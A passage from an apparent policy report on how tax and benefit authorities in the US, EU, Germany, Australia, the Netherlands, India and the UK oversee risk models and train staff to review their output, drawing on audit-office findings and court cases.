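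Outsiders have little chance of checking how officials use this discretion. GAO found that 65 of the 126 AI uses in the IRS's internal inventory were either too sensitive to publish or research projects exempt from publication.

### Six words on training

The project team for a high-impact model must meet seven minimum requirements: test the model before use, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train staff, provide human oversight, offer appeals or other remedies, and consult users and the public. The AI Assurance Team must review this work before the accountable official accepts the risk of using the model. The policy calls this review independent, but the team's members, who come from several divisions, all work within the IRS.

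The training requirement reads, in full, "Ensure adequate human training and assessment". The policy refers to a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, for details. The memorandum calls for enough training that people who operate high-impact AI can interpret its output and manage the risks, but it sets no syllabus or pass mark for tax auditors. A division could try to satisfy it with a half-hour video about AI in general, or by teaching auditors what they need to know to question a flag, along the lines of the earlier table of skills by role. The assurance team has no written standard for deciding which is adequate.

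The word "assessment" may be more useful than "training". If it means assessing the people who use the model, the IRS could meet the requirement by testing whether they notice wrong scores in closed files, though a short quiz at the end of the video might also qualify.

The impact assessment must cover at least the model's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its potential impacts, the schedule for reassessment, its costs, the result of the independent review, and the official's acceptance of the risk. A team could complete every item without stating who will check the model's scores or how much time they will have for each case.

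The policy is more specific about generative AI. Staff may not use a tool's output in government business unless a person has directly checked that it is true, and they can be dismissed for breaking this rule. The policy also warns that these tools can invent plausible falsehoods and tells staff not to let them replace their own judgment. Auditors therefore have clearer instructions for using a chatbot's answer than for using a risk score.

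Record-keeping rules could make errors harder to trace. The IRS must keep documentation of an AI use for as long as the system operates and for three years afterwards, but it has to keep the prompts staff typed into a tool for only one year, and test logs only until new ones replace them. By the time a long corporate audit ends without a change, the IRS may have deleted the prompts that helped start it, and nobody could then tell whether the tool or its user made the mistake.

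### Waivers and pilots

An IRS division can also seek a waiver from a requirement. The accountable official must argue in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The assurance team and the board review the request, but only the Treasury's chief AI officer can grant the waiver. That officer can't delegate the decision to anyone at the IRS, must certify each year that the waiver is still necessary, and can revoke it at any time.

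The second ground could matter for training. A division that had lost many of its auditors might argue that sending the rest on a course would impede critical work. The argument would have some merit, but reviewers in a short-staffed division also have less time per case and are more likely to defer to a model.

Pilot projects are easier to start, because the IRS can approve them itself. The chief data and analytics officer certifies that a pilot may go ahead without one or more of the requirements, and the board makes the final decision. The policy counts pilots as operational use, so they can affect real taxpayers. For example, a pilot of a selection model could lead to audits before anyone had trained the reviewers.

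Pilots are also the best opportunity to learn whether training works. The IRS could train a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and compare how well the two groups reject false flags. The other half would go without training for a while, which a pilot certification allows.

### European Union rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a much more specific rule on deference to AI output, but it doesn't apply to most tax audit models. The Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output. Organisations that use such systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

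These duties mostly don't apply to tax authorities. Under Recital 59, part of the Act's introductory text, AI systems intended specifically for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. This exemption would normally cover a model that picks businesses for VAT audits, but it might not cover one that helps investigators build a criminal case for tax fraud. The boundary may be hard to draw when an ordinary audit turns into a criminal investigation, because the same score may have led to both.

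Other high-risk categories could still apply, such as the one covering systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. If a tax authority also pays benefits, its models for checking those claims might fall under the stricter rules even when its audit models do not.

Article 4, on AI literacy, is broader because it applies at every level of risk. As adopted, it requires organisations that use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff know enough about it, taking into account the staff's experience and the people the system affects. This duty took effect in February 2025. Like the American rule, it doesn't list what staff must learn.

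In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the duty in Article 4 of the AI Act with one for the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy. The proposal was part of the package that led to the 2026 amendments to the Act, so tax authorities can't assume that the 2024 wording still applies. The Commission also proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to take effect in August 2026. A postponement makes little difference to ordinary audit selection because those duties hardly covered it.

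### Random cases in German law

Germany's tax code, the *Abgabenordnung*, does not mention training in its rules for risk models, but it does require random selection. Section 88(5) allows tax authorities to use automated risk management systems to decide which cases need further checks, on four conditions:

- The system must select enough cases at random for officials to examine in full.
- Officials must examine the matters that the system flags.
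- Officials must be able to choose other cases for a full examination themselves.
- The authority must regularly review whether the system is meeting its aims.

These conditions deal with errors that a reviewer of flagged cases would never see. German law allows a tax office to assess a return entirely by computer if there is no reason for an official to handle it. A return with an error that the system doesn't recognise may therefore go through without anyone looking at it. Random selection gives the authority a chance to find such returns. The third condition lets an official act on local knowledge, for example when a shop that looks busy declares very little income.

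The law doesn't define how many random cases are "sufficient". If 1% of unflagged returns contain a serious error, an office that examines 100 of them at random has about a 37% chance of finding none. It would need to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A single office may therefore learn little from its own sample, so pooling results across offices makes sense.

The rule on flagged cases is also open to interpretation. Officials must examine the matters that the system has flagged, but not necessarily the whole return, so an official who checks a flagged travel claim and ignores an implausible rental loss on the next page could still comply. The rule doesn't specify what counts as an examination, so an official might spend an hour on a flag or only a few seconds. Outsiders can't easily judge the result, because the law forbids publishing details of the system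 where this could endanger equal and lawful taxation. The secrecy is understandable, since taxpayers who knew the thresholds could stay just below them.

| | IRS policy, 2026 | EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | German tax code, section 88(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that select tax audits | Presumed high-impact | Mostly outside the high-risk rules | Covered |
| Training | "Adequate" | "Sufficient" AI literacy | Not mentioned |
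| Human review | Required in general terms | Detailed rules, but only for high-risk systems | Officials examine flagged matters |
| Random cases | Not among the seven requirements | No general requirement | Required, in a "sufficient" number |

The German approach would make it easiest to measure a model's errors, because it creates some of the necessary data. The American approach focuses more on the people who use the model. An authority could adopt both. France gave up random audits in order to protect revenue, which suggests that it helps to require random selection by law.

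### Who was left to carry out the US policy

By the time the IRS adopted its policy, it had lost many of the staff needed to carry it out. GAO's March 2026 report gives figures for 2025, mostly from interviews with IRS officials.

| Group | Loss in 2025 | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| Research and analytics unit | 63 employees with AI duties, about 10% of the unit | Built, researched and oversaw AI |
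| AI governance team | More than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors | Maintained the inventory and helped divisions follow the rules |
| Chief technology officer's AI team | Half its staff | Supported 11 AI projects, 10 of which it paused or suspended |
| Procurement office | More than 40% of its staff | Managed contracts, which about 80% of AI uses involved |

The figure of 63 includes people who worked on AI only part of the time. The IRS later rehired some of the people it had dismissed, but officials told GAO that it had moved many of them, and other AI staff, to different work. Three directors of groups heavily involved in AI also resigned. The governance team's losses are probably the most serious for oversight, because its remaining staff have to help every division apply the policy.

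The IRS had not identified which skills it needed for AI or made a plan to fill the gaps. A personnel official said the Treasury and the IRS had to finish their strategic plans first. A manager can't judge whether the required training is adequate without knowing what skills it is supposed to produce.

GAO focused more on the skills needed to support AI, such as data science, than on the skills of auditors who receive scores. Hiring more data scientists would help auditors indirectly, because data scientists could tell them how often flags of a certain type prove false. But even if the IRS hired all the data scientists it wants, auditors might still treat a score of 0.8 as proof.

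A hiring freeze prevented the IRS from recruiting data scientists under its special hiring authority, so it had to rely on training existing staff. Officials described Treasury courses in subjects such as data literacy and said demand for AI training had grown. GAO concluded that training could close some but not all of the gaps.

The IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025. It hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, but its total headcount hardly changed that year. According to Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*, the inspector general considers the current headcount consistent with historical levels but says that the cuts "resulted in the departure of many experienced employees".

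Headcount is a poor guide to how well the IRS can check its models. A new auditor can fill a vacant post in weeks but may need years to recognise that an odd-looking return is normal for a trucking company. Officials described to GAO short-term plans to hire customer support and audit staff, so the new recruits may increase the number of audits sooner than they improve the models.

### Fewer audits, less data

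Losing auditors can also make the models worse. IRS officials told GAO that fewer enforcement staff would mean fewer audits, and so fewer results to train models on. They were particularly concerned about retraining after a change in tax law, when taxpayers may behave in new ways and older results become less useful. They warned that weaker models could reduce revenue and lead to more no-change audits.

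The warning applies to some models more than others. Cutting ordinary audits would directly weaken supervised models that learn from them. The IRS could still train its anomaly models, but it would have fewer audit results to check them against. DIF would weaken only if the IRS also cut its research audits.

In the earlier invented example, an authority audited 1,000 unflagged returns at random and estimated that its model had missed between about 2,300 and 4,500 non-compliant taxpayers. With only 500 random audits, the range would widen to roughly 1,800 to 5,000. The model could then get considerably worse from one year to the next without the authority being able to distinguish the change from chance variation.

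With fewer auditors, managers are also likely to keep the cases with the highest scores and drop the rest. That would be a sensible way to protect revenue this year, but the model would then get almost no new training data on returns with middling scores, where its ranking is least certain. An authority facing cuts should therefore reserve enough staff to audit a small random sample of returns before deciding which other audits to drop.

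One official told GAO that the IRS might not deploy a model for prioritising returns because the programme might no longer have staff to do the audits. Not deploying the model would be less harmful than using it with nobody to check it, but the IRS would have paid for a model it couldn't use.

### One model in three settings

The inventory entries show how easily a model can be used for purposes other than the one its builders tested it for. GAO found that the IRS had developed a model to select returns for research audits, and that two other divisions now use it to select ordinary audits based on risk. All three uses shared one inventory entry. GAO wanted separate entries because the risks and benefits can differ in each setting. IRS officials disagreed, saying that all three uses had a similar goal.

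GAO has the better argument. Research audits are meant to measure non-compliance, while ordinary audits are meant to find it. The divisions may also deal with different taxpayers, so the same score can mean a different chance of error in each. If 60% of flags were right in one division, an auditor in another who relied on that figure might be badly misled. With a single entry, the IRS could also assess the model only once and miss a problem that arises in just one setting.

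In another case, two divisions had separate tools for finding audit issues on the same tax form. The team behind the newer tool said it might have avoided some of the work if it had known about the older one. GAO treats this mainly as a risk of waste, but the overlap could also help with oversight. If the IRS ran both tools on the same returns, an experienced auditor could examine the cases where they disagreed, since at least one tool would probably be wrong.

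GAO found at least one quality issue in 62 inventory entries, and more than a quarter of AI uses had no stated benefit. The governance team suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 because it lacked staff. An incomplete entry doesn't prove that a model is bad or that its reviewers are careless. GAO examined records and interviewed officials but didn't test whether anyone would notice a wrong score.

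### Missing assessments in September 2026

TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (November 2024) called for faster progress on AI governance at the IRS. The IRS had a central review process at the time, but suspended it in March 2025 while federal guidance was changing. The February 2026 policy restored central reviews for parts of the work on high-impact AI.

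TIGTA then looked at how the IRS was managing the risks. It issued its report, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, on 24 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS now has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

TIGTA looked at the records for five of the IRS's AI uses (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). One had documents describing how the IRS had tested the data, and the other four had no testing documents. Managers in the research unit said they had checked the data but had not made it a priority to write down or standardise the procedure.

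The managers may well have done the checks, and five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is. But undocumented checks are of little use to anyone else. If an IRS auditor suspected a data fault like the one at the Allegheny hotline, a test record could show whether anyone had checked the inputs before the model went into use. Without one, the auditor would have to find a data scientist who remembered, and many have left.

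TIGTA recommended a standard, documented process for judging whether data are fit for use. The IRS agreed and said it had already put the recommendation into practice. It also agreed to follow OMB's requirements for high-impact AI and said it would complete impact assessments for the systems already in use "as of November 2026".

That reply suggests the IRS was using some high-impact models before it had finished assessing them. GAO gives April 2026 as the deadline for agencies to implement certain AI governance policies. If that deadline covered the assessments, the IRS planned to finish them about seven months late.

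Even a complete set of assessments would provide little information about training, because the assessments aren't required to cover reviewers' skills. TIGTA's May 2025 report had called for using audit results to judge models already in service, which is closer to a real test.

### Progress on GAO's recommendations

GAO made eight recommendations in March 2026, and the IRS agreed with all of them. The first was to identify the skills the agency needs for AI and plan how to fill the gaps. Three others covered the quality of the inventory and the guidance and communication about it, and a fifth covered finding existing contracts that involve AI. The remaining three asked the IRS to coordinate AI projects between divisions, link each project to the agency's goals and measure its results.

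The IRS met part of one recommendation before GAO published the report. GAO's draft had called for clearer policy and communication about which AI belongs in the inventory. Officials in criminal investigations had left several contracted tools out of the inventory, partly because they found the existing requirements unclear. The February 2026 policy clarified the rules for contracted and sensitive systems, so GAO narrowed the recommendation to communication with staff.

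Progress on skills is harder to see. The 4,000 hires alone don't meet the first recommendation, which is to produce a list of skills and a plan. TIGTA's September findings also suggest that written procedures were still patchy six months after GAO's report, although those findings concerned data testing rather than the inventory.

The recommendation on measuring results could help reviewers the most if the IRS interprets it broadly. The IRS already measured its models' technical performance, and GAO wanted it to also measure what the models contribute to the agency's goals, such as the staff time they save. Time saved is a risky measure for an audit model when used alone, because a division can save a lot of time by having reviewers approve every flag. The IRS would measure results more fairly if it also reported how many false flags reviewers stopped before an audit began.

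### Australia's 43 models

The ATO seems to have had more staff continuity than the IRS did in 2025, or at least its watchdog reported no cuts on that scale, but it also struggled to document and monitor its models. The watchdog, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), published its findings in February 2025 in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office*.

In May 2024, the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) was using 43 AI models it had built. By August, 74% of its models in use still had no completed data ethics assessment, the Australian National Audit Office found. That is about 32 models if the total was still 43. The count covers all the models the ATO built, including those unrelated to audits, but not tools it buys, such as Copilot.

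ANAO judged the ATO's arrangements for adopting AI "partly effective", according to the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy. The judgment covered governance, model design and deployment, and monitoring and evaluation. Leahey (2025), in the Bloomberg Tax commentary *Week in Insights*, is harsher and writes of systemic failures. Leahey says the ATO did not monitor the 43 models sufficiently or ensure that others could reproduce and audit their results.

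Reproducibility matters most when someone challenges a decision. Suppose a café owner objects in 2026 to an audit that began with a score from 2024. To check the score, an official needs the version of the model used then and the data it received. If the ATO has since retrained the model and kept neither, the current version might give a different score, and the official couldn't tell whether the original score was wrong or the model had changed.

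Monitoring would help the ATO notice gradual failures, such as some debt-collection models becoming less accurate after the pandemic pause in enforcement. A monthly comparison of predicted and actual payments could have shown this decline, which an official handling one debtor at a time would have had trouble seeing.

The ATO agreed to all seven of ANAO's recommendations, which covered governance, risk management, evaluation and information management. In its response, the ATO (2025) said that strong oversight and accountability for its models were important. It told Global Government Forum that it was expanding its policies to mention AI more explicitly, and that its existing rules on data and technology already broadly applied (*Australian tax agency to implement audit report's recommendations on AI governance*).

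The existing rules may well have applied, but the ethics assessments were still unfinished. More explicit wording could help if staff had been unsure whether the rules covered their models, but it would change little if they had lacked time. An updated figure for the share of models without an assessment would be better evidence of progress than a new policy.

The ATO has also added the misuse of data and analytics to the major risks it tracks across the organisation, according to *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office*, the ANAO's outline of a possible further examination. The ANAO could use that examination to test whether ATO officers notice wrong scores, as well as to check records.

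## Failures of human review in the Netherlands, India and the United Kingdom

The American and Australian watchdogs mostly examined records, so they could report missing tests and assessments but not whether officials had let errors through. In the Netherlands, India and the United Kingdom, officials did let errors through, and a regulator, a court and an audit office later found out how. The Dutch and British cases concern family benefits that the tax authority pays, but the checks resemble those in tax work because staff decide what happens to claims selected using data.

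These are only the failures that someone noticed, so they can't be used to estimate how often officials defer to a system, but they do show what information officials had when an error got through.

### Nationality in the Dutch risk model

The benefits department of the Dutch tax authority, called Toeslagen, pays childcare benefit to about 583,000 households. It pays in advance and recovers any overpayment later. From April 2013 to November 2019, it ran a learning model every month to find applications likely to contain errors, so staff could correct them before parents built up large debts.

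*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, describes how the model combined a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, into a risk score from 0 to 1. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, and Toeslagen withheld payment until they had finished.

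One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, though never by enough to trigger a check on its own. The finance ministry gave two reasons for using the indicator in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). While Toeslagen was building the model, a criminal group had been bringing people from Bulgaria to claim benefits in their names. Staff had also found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality, who sometimes had trouble with the application process. Toeslagen included the indicator in the model because it predicted errors in past applications.

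A benefits lawyer could have objected to the use of nationality as an indicator without any statistics, because entitlement depends on living in the country lawfully, which many people do without being Dutch. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that Toeslagen could have used an indicator that also covered registered EU citizens and people with a valid residence permit. Because this less intrusive option existed, the regulator found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, but did not find enough evidence to call it racial discrimination.

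The deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator in 2013 and, after hearing Toeslagen's explanation, said the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. Toeslagen kept the indicator in the childcare model until October 2018 and removed it then because retraining had shown that nationality no longer helped to predict errors, not because of the legal objection.

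### What the Dutch reviewers could see

The staff who checked the selected applications knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance. They compared each application with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something looked wrong.

There is a case for withholding the score from reviewers, as the IRS does with the classifiers who screen mid-sized corporations. But the Dutch reviewers knew that their cases had been selected, and they couldn't challenge the reasons because they weren't told them. Austrian auditors wanted reasons mainly to know where to look. If the Dutch reviewers had seen "not a Dutch national" listed on the screen, one of them might have asked why that mattered for a parent with a residence permit.

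Reviewers could see an applicant's nationality in the benefits system but, as with the American tax credit audits, they couldn't tell from the files they handled whether the model selected too many people from one group. In April 2022 the ministry published a comparison between the people selected and everyone receiving the benefits (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022). It covered about 79,000 people whom the model had selected between 2014 and 2019 and whose applications for childcare or rent benefit had then been checked by staff. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. This was partly because people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, but the ministry had already said in 2021 that it couldn't rule out bias.

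The 2022 analysis identified a second indicator linked to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number. According to the model's documentation, this indicator was meant to show how long someone had been in the Netherlands. A 40-year-old who arrived last year has a much newer number than one who grew up there, so the score would still have partly reflected nationality even if the nationality indicator had been deleted.

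Reviewers' decisions were fed back into the model as examples of correct and incorrect applications, along with some applications that Toeslagen had picked at random. Some of the reviewers' decisions were wrong. If parents didn't send a document, or Toeslagen failed to record it properly, staff could reduce a benefit to which the family was entitled. If such a case was labelled incorrect in the training data, it would have made the model more likely to flag similar families because of a paperwork error.

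Toeslagen evaluated the model's technical performance and what the checks brought in, but the Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that it had thought too little about the model's purpose and overall results. The ministry wants future models to have a proper feedback loop between data specialists and reviewers.

The regulator's inquiry began with a tip in April 2017. In July 2017, the tax authority told the regulator that nationality was not a selection criterion. The director of Toeslagen conceded only in April 2019 that this was incorrect or incomplete. The regulator then obtained the scorecards, which list the indicators and their weights. It could confirm the use of nationality only from March 2016 because Toeslagen had not documented the model's earlier training, although the tax authority said the indicator dated from 2013. Toeslagen shut the model down permanently in July 2020, and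 in 2021 the regulator decided to fine the finance minister.

By then the scores had spread beyond the reviewers. Toeslagen had added them to the files of a team that screened reports of abuse, and had used them to choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that investigations into organised benefit fraud did not use the model, and had to correct this in its April 2022 letter. The scores that investigators received this way were meant for ranking applications for a routine check and were not evidence of fraud.

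### Dutch law and recovery policy

The model was only one part of the Dutch benefits affair, in which the authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded back thousands of euros. The model selected applications but didn't decide who was entitled to a benefit or how much a family had to repay.

Staff made those decisions by applying the law strictly, as they did until the end of 2019. If a parent had failed to pay a small part of their share of the childcare costs, an official could stop the benefit and reclaim it. A model that selected only applications with real errors would still have sent such parents into the same procedure, and so would a random draw. The model influenced which families faced the rule, but how much they lost depended on the rule and how staff applied it. The Ministerie van Financiën accepts that checks meant to prevent large repayment demands often produced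 them.

Staff also singled out nationalities without using the model. In January 2014, during a fraud investigation, an employee requested a list of all Ghanaian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit since the start of 2013. The scan found no link between nationality and abuse. The following month, staff ran a similar search for Bulgarians. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged this use of nationality discriminatory as well, so replacing the model with officials' own judgment would not have solved the problem.

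Other inquiries focused on enforcement, and their findings do not depend on how the model calculated its scores. According to the regulator, the national ombudsman found in 2017 that Toeslagen had been disproportionately harsh, and an advisory committee later concluded that Toeslagen had deliberately sought out and crossed the limits of enforcement.

### Invented court decisions in India

India's National Faceless Assessment Centre carries out income tax assessments online, without the officer and the taxpayer meeting. In March 2025, one of its officers issued an assessment against the company KMG Wires. The amount at stake was ₹27.91 crore (279.1 million rupees), according to Bar & Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer*. To justify adding to the company's declared income, the officer cited three court decisions that the Bombay High Court said "do not exist at all".

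The company challenged the assessment in the Bombay High Court, which quashed it on 6 October 2025 in *KMG Wires (P.) Ltd. v. National Faceless Assessment Centre* (2025). The judges observed that people now tend to rely heavily on the results a system produces. LiveLaw's *'Don't Blindly Trust AI'; Bombay High Court Quashes Income Tax Assessment* reports that, according to the court, officials with quasi-judicial functions, who decide on people's rights much as a judge would, must not rely on such results blindly and must cross-verify them before use.

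The missing check was easy, since anyone with access to a legal database can look up three citations in a few minutes without knowing how a language model works. It takes more skill to notice that a tool has wrongly summarised a real decision, because the official has to read the judgment and understand whether it supports the point. A rule that only requires staff to confirm that a case exists would not catch this error. The IRS rule is broader and requires a person to directly check generated output for truth.

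The assessment had other faults besides the invented cases. The officer disallowed some purchases, saying the supplier had not answered a notice, although the supplier had sent a detailed reply with documents confirming the sale, according to a legal digest of the ruling, *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC (Bombay High Court)*. The officer also added ₹22.66 crore to the company's income as a "peak balance" without giving it notice or a chance to respond, according to a summary by the Indian broker Angel One.

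The officer relied on three nonexistent decisions and overlooked a letter sent in reply. Missing the letter suggests a wider problem than excessive trust in AI, perhaps haste or too many cases. A course on the weaknesses of chatbots might have prevented the false citations, but the assessment would probably still have failed in court because of the overlooked reply and the missing notice.

The court sent the case back to the officer and set a deadline of 31 December. It ordered a new notice with reasons, a personal hearing, and verification of every judicial reference before the officer relied on it. The references would now be checked before the taxpayer received a bill, as they should have been originally. But the company had to go to a High Court to get this remedy, and a small trader with a similar assessment might not be able to afford to do so.

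### British travel records without a payroll check

In autumn 2025, HMRC stopped child benefit for thousands of families because travel records suggested that they had left the United Kingdom. It used data matching, which compares two sets of records, with no learning model or risk score. The case is still relevant to oversight of models because staff had to decide how far to trust a computer-generated flag.

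Most claimants must live in the UK, but parents often don't tell HMRC when they move abroad. The Home Office, which runs border control, holds passenger details that airlines submit before departure. These show who intended to travel, so they can include people who never boarded. The Home Office warned that the data were only a starting point for enquiries and couldn't establish residence on their own, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

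HMRC followed that advice in a 2024 pilot. The Home Office compared the records of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants with its travel data and identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced compliance staff then checked the records of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax, for signs that these people were still working. This took some judgment, because a person can receive a British company pension while living in Spain, and a company director's pay is weak evidence of where the director lives. The payroll check removed 527 people. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 others and found 61% of them ineligible.

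HMRC planned to use former tax credits staff with compliance experience for the full rollout, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. It considered the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. A minister gave a different reason in a written answer, that HMRC excluded the check "in order to streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025). Operations staff, analysts and policy staff decided to move the check at a workshop in May 2025. Nobody formally assessed the risk, and no senior official was responsible for the whole exercise.

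The search period also grew unintentionally from 12 months to five years. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the Home Office was still matching a similar share of claimants. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question a parent about an absence that had ended before the child was born.

By October 2025, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in all of them. It told the National Audit Office that none of these decisions were automated, because staff had to act before a payment stopped. But those staff had little evidence beyond the travel match. If a mother in Belfast flew to Spain, returned through Dublin and drove home across the border, the data would show her leaving the UK and not returning. A payslip from a Belfast employer could have indicated that she was back, but staff no longer looked for one before stopping payments. The Detail's *'Disastrous'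 anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one affected family had a child who had a seizure at the departure gate.

### How HMRC found the problem

HMRC's routine indicators didn't show that anything was wrong. It tracked losses prevented and the number of non-compliant claims, and complaints about child benefit as a whole didn't rise. But the number of calls staff handled from affected claimants rose from 403 in the week beginning 22 September to 2,156 in the week beginning 13 October, around the time HMRC realised that it had to act. Journalists and members of parliament were also raising the problem. HMRC still opened 5,240 enquiries in the following week, the most in any week, before stopping at the end of the month.

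HMRC had dropped the payroll check because it was too difficult for the temporary staff, but within weeks it had trained them to do a simpler version that only looked for continuing employment. By mid-November this had restored payments to 5,327 families. If HMRC had prepared the simpler check over the summer, those families would probably have kept their payments.

Dropping the payroll check was a "costly error", as the chair of parliament's Treasury Committee said (BBC, *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*), but it doesn't explain most of the wrongful suspensions. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and found 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300, or 39%, ineligible, according to its chief executive's letter to the committee (Marks, 2026). The payroll check cleared 5,327 of the eligible claimants, which leaves roughly 9,100. HMRC would have suspended many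 of them even with the check in place, because payroll records don't cover people who are self-employed or have no job.

These claimants lost their payments because HMRC suspended them before making enquiries. It had done the same in the pilot, when 1,411 claimants whose payments it stopped were in fact eligible. HMRC regarded the pilot's 61% rate of ineligible claims as support for immediate suspension. That rate is good for selecting cases, but it also means that about four in ten suspensions were wrong.

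Without the 5,327 cleared cases, about 51% of the remaining claimants were ineligible, so the missing check accounts for around half of the fall in precision from 61% to 39%. The comparison is rough. During the rollout, HMRC began letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which probably let some ineligible claimants through. In the pilot, it ended payments to anyone who didn't reply to its letter, so some of the 61% may have been eligible parents.

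Early results were even less reliable and, like the IRS's early no-change rates, made selection look worse than it was. At the end of December, only 8% of closed cases were ineligible, because HMRC had closed the easy, eligible ones first. By February the share was 41%. In Northern Ireland, even the final figures were very poor, with 744 of 826 claimants eligible.

HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week and a separate team checking how staff handled each one. It resumed checking payroll records before contacting claimants, added ferry and rail data, and excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything. Almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July were ineligible. That is only moderately better than the earlier 39%, so the time to reply probably protects eligible families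 more than the improved selection does.

HMRC apologised to the original families, backdated their payments and offered compensation to those who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC identify what staff an exercise needs and, if it can't get them, reassess the risks before deciding whether to go ahead.

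### What each official lacked

| | Netherlands | India | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was missing | Reasons for the selection | Verification of the cited decisions | A second source on residence |
| Who could have supplied it | Data specialists who knew the indicators | The officer, using a legal database | Experienced compliance staff |
| Where the alarm came from | Tips to the regulator | The company's court case | Claimants, politicians and journalists |
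| Time before it ended | More than five years, for nationality in the childcare model | About seven months | About three months |

Training would have helped some of these officials much more than others. A Dutch reviewer could have taken a good course on risk scores and still not have known that nationality raised them. The Indian officer needed the habit of looking things up, and perhaps the time to do it. HMRC already employed people who could do the payroll check, but they weren't on the team when the rollout began. Giving all these officials the same course on AI would have fixed little in the Netherlands or the United Kingdom.

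The people affected could recognise some of these errors much more easily than others. A parent knows she lives in Belfast, and a company's lawyers can search for a court decision. But a parent whose payment is late cannot tell that her nationality contributed to the delay. This may be why the Dutch fault lasted so much longer, though three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

About 61% of the suspended British claimants were eligible, but this is not a rate of deference. HMRC's procedure told staff to suspend first, so the figure measures the procedure more than their judgment. The 79,000 people in the Dutch analysis include people whose applications staff rightly corrected, people they cleared and people they treated wrongly. For India, calculating a rate would require knowing how many assessments officers prepared with AI and how many invented citations they caught and deleted. The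 deleted citations do not appear in court rulings.

Complaints are also much less likely to reveal errors in a taxpayer's or claimant's favour. A parent who had moved to France by car would not have appeared in the flight data, and would have had no reason to complain to HMRC about still receiving payments.
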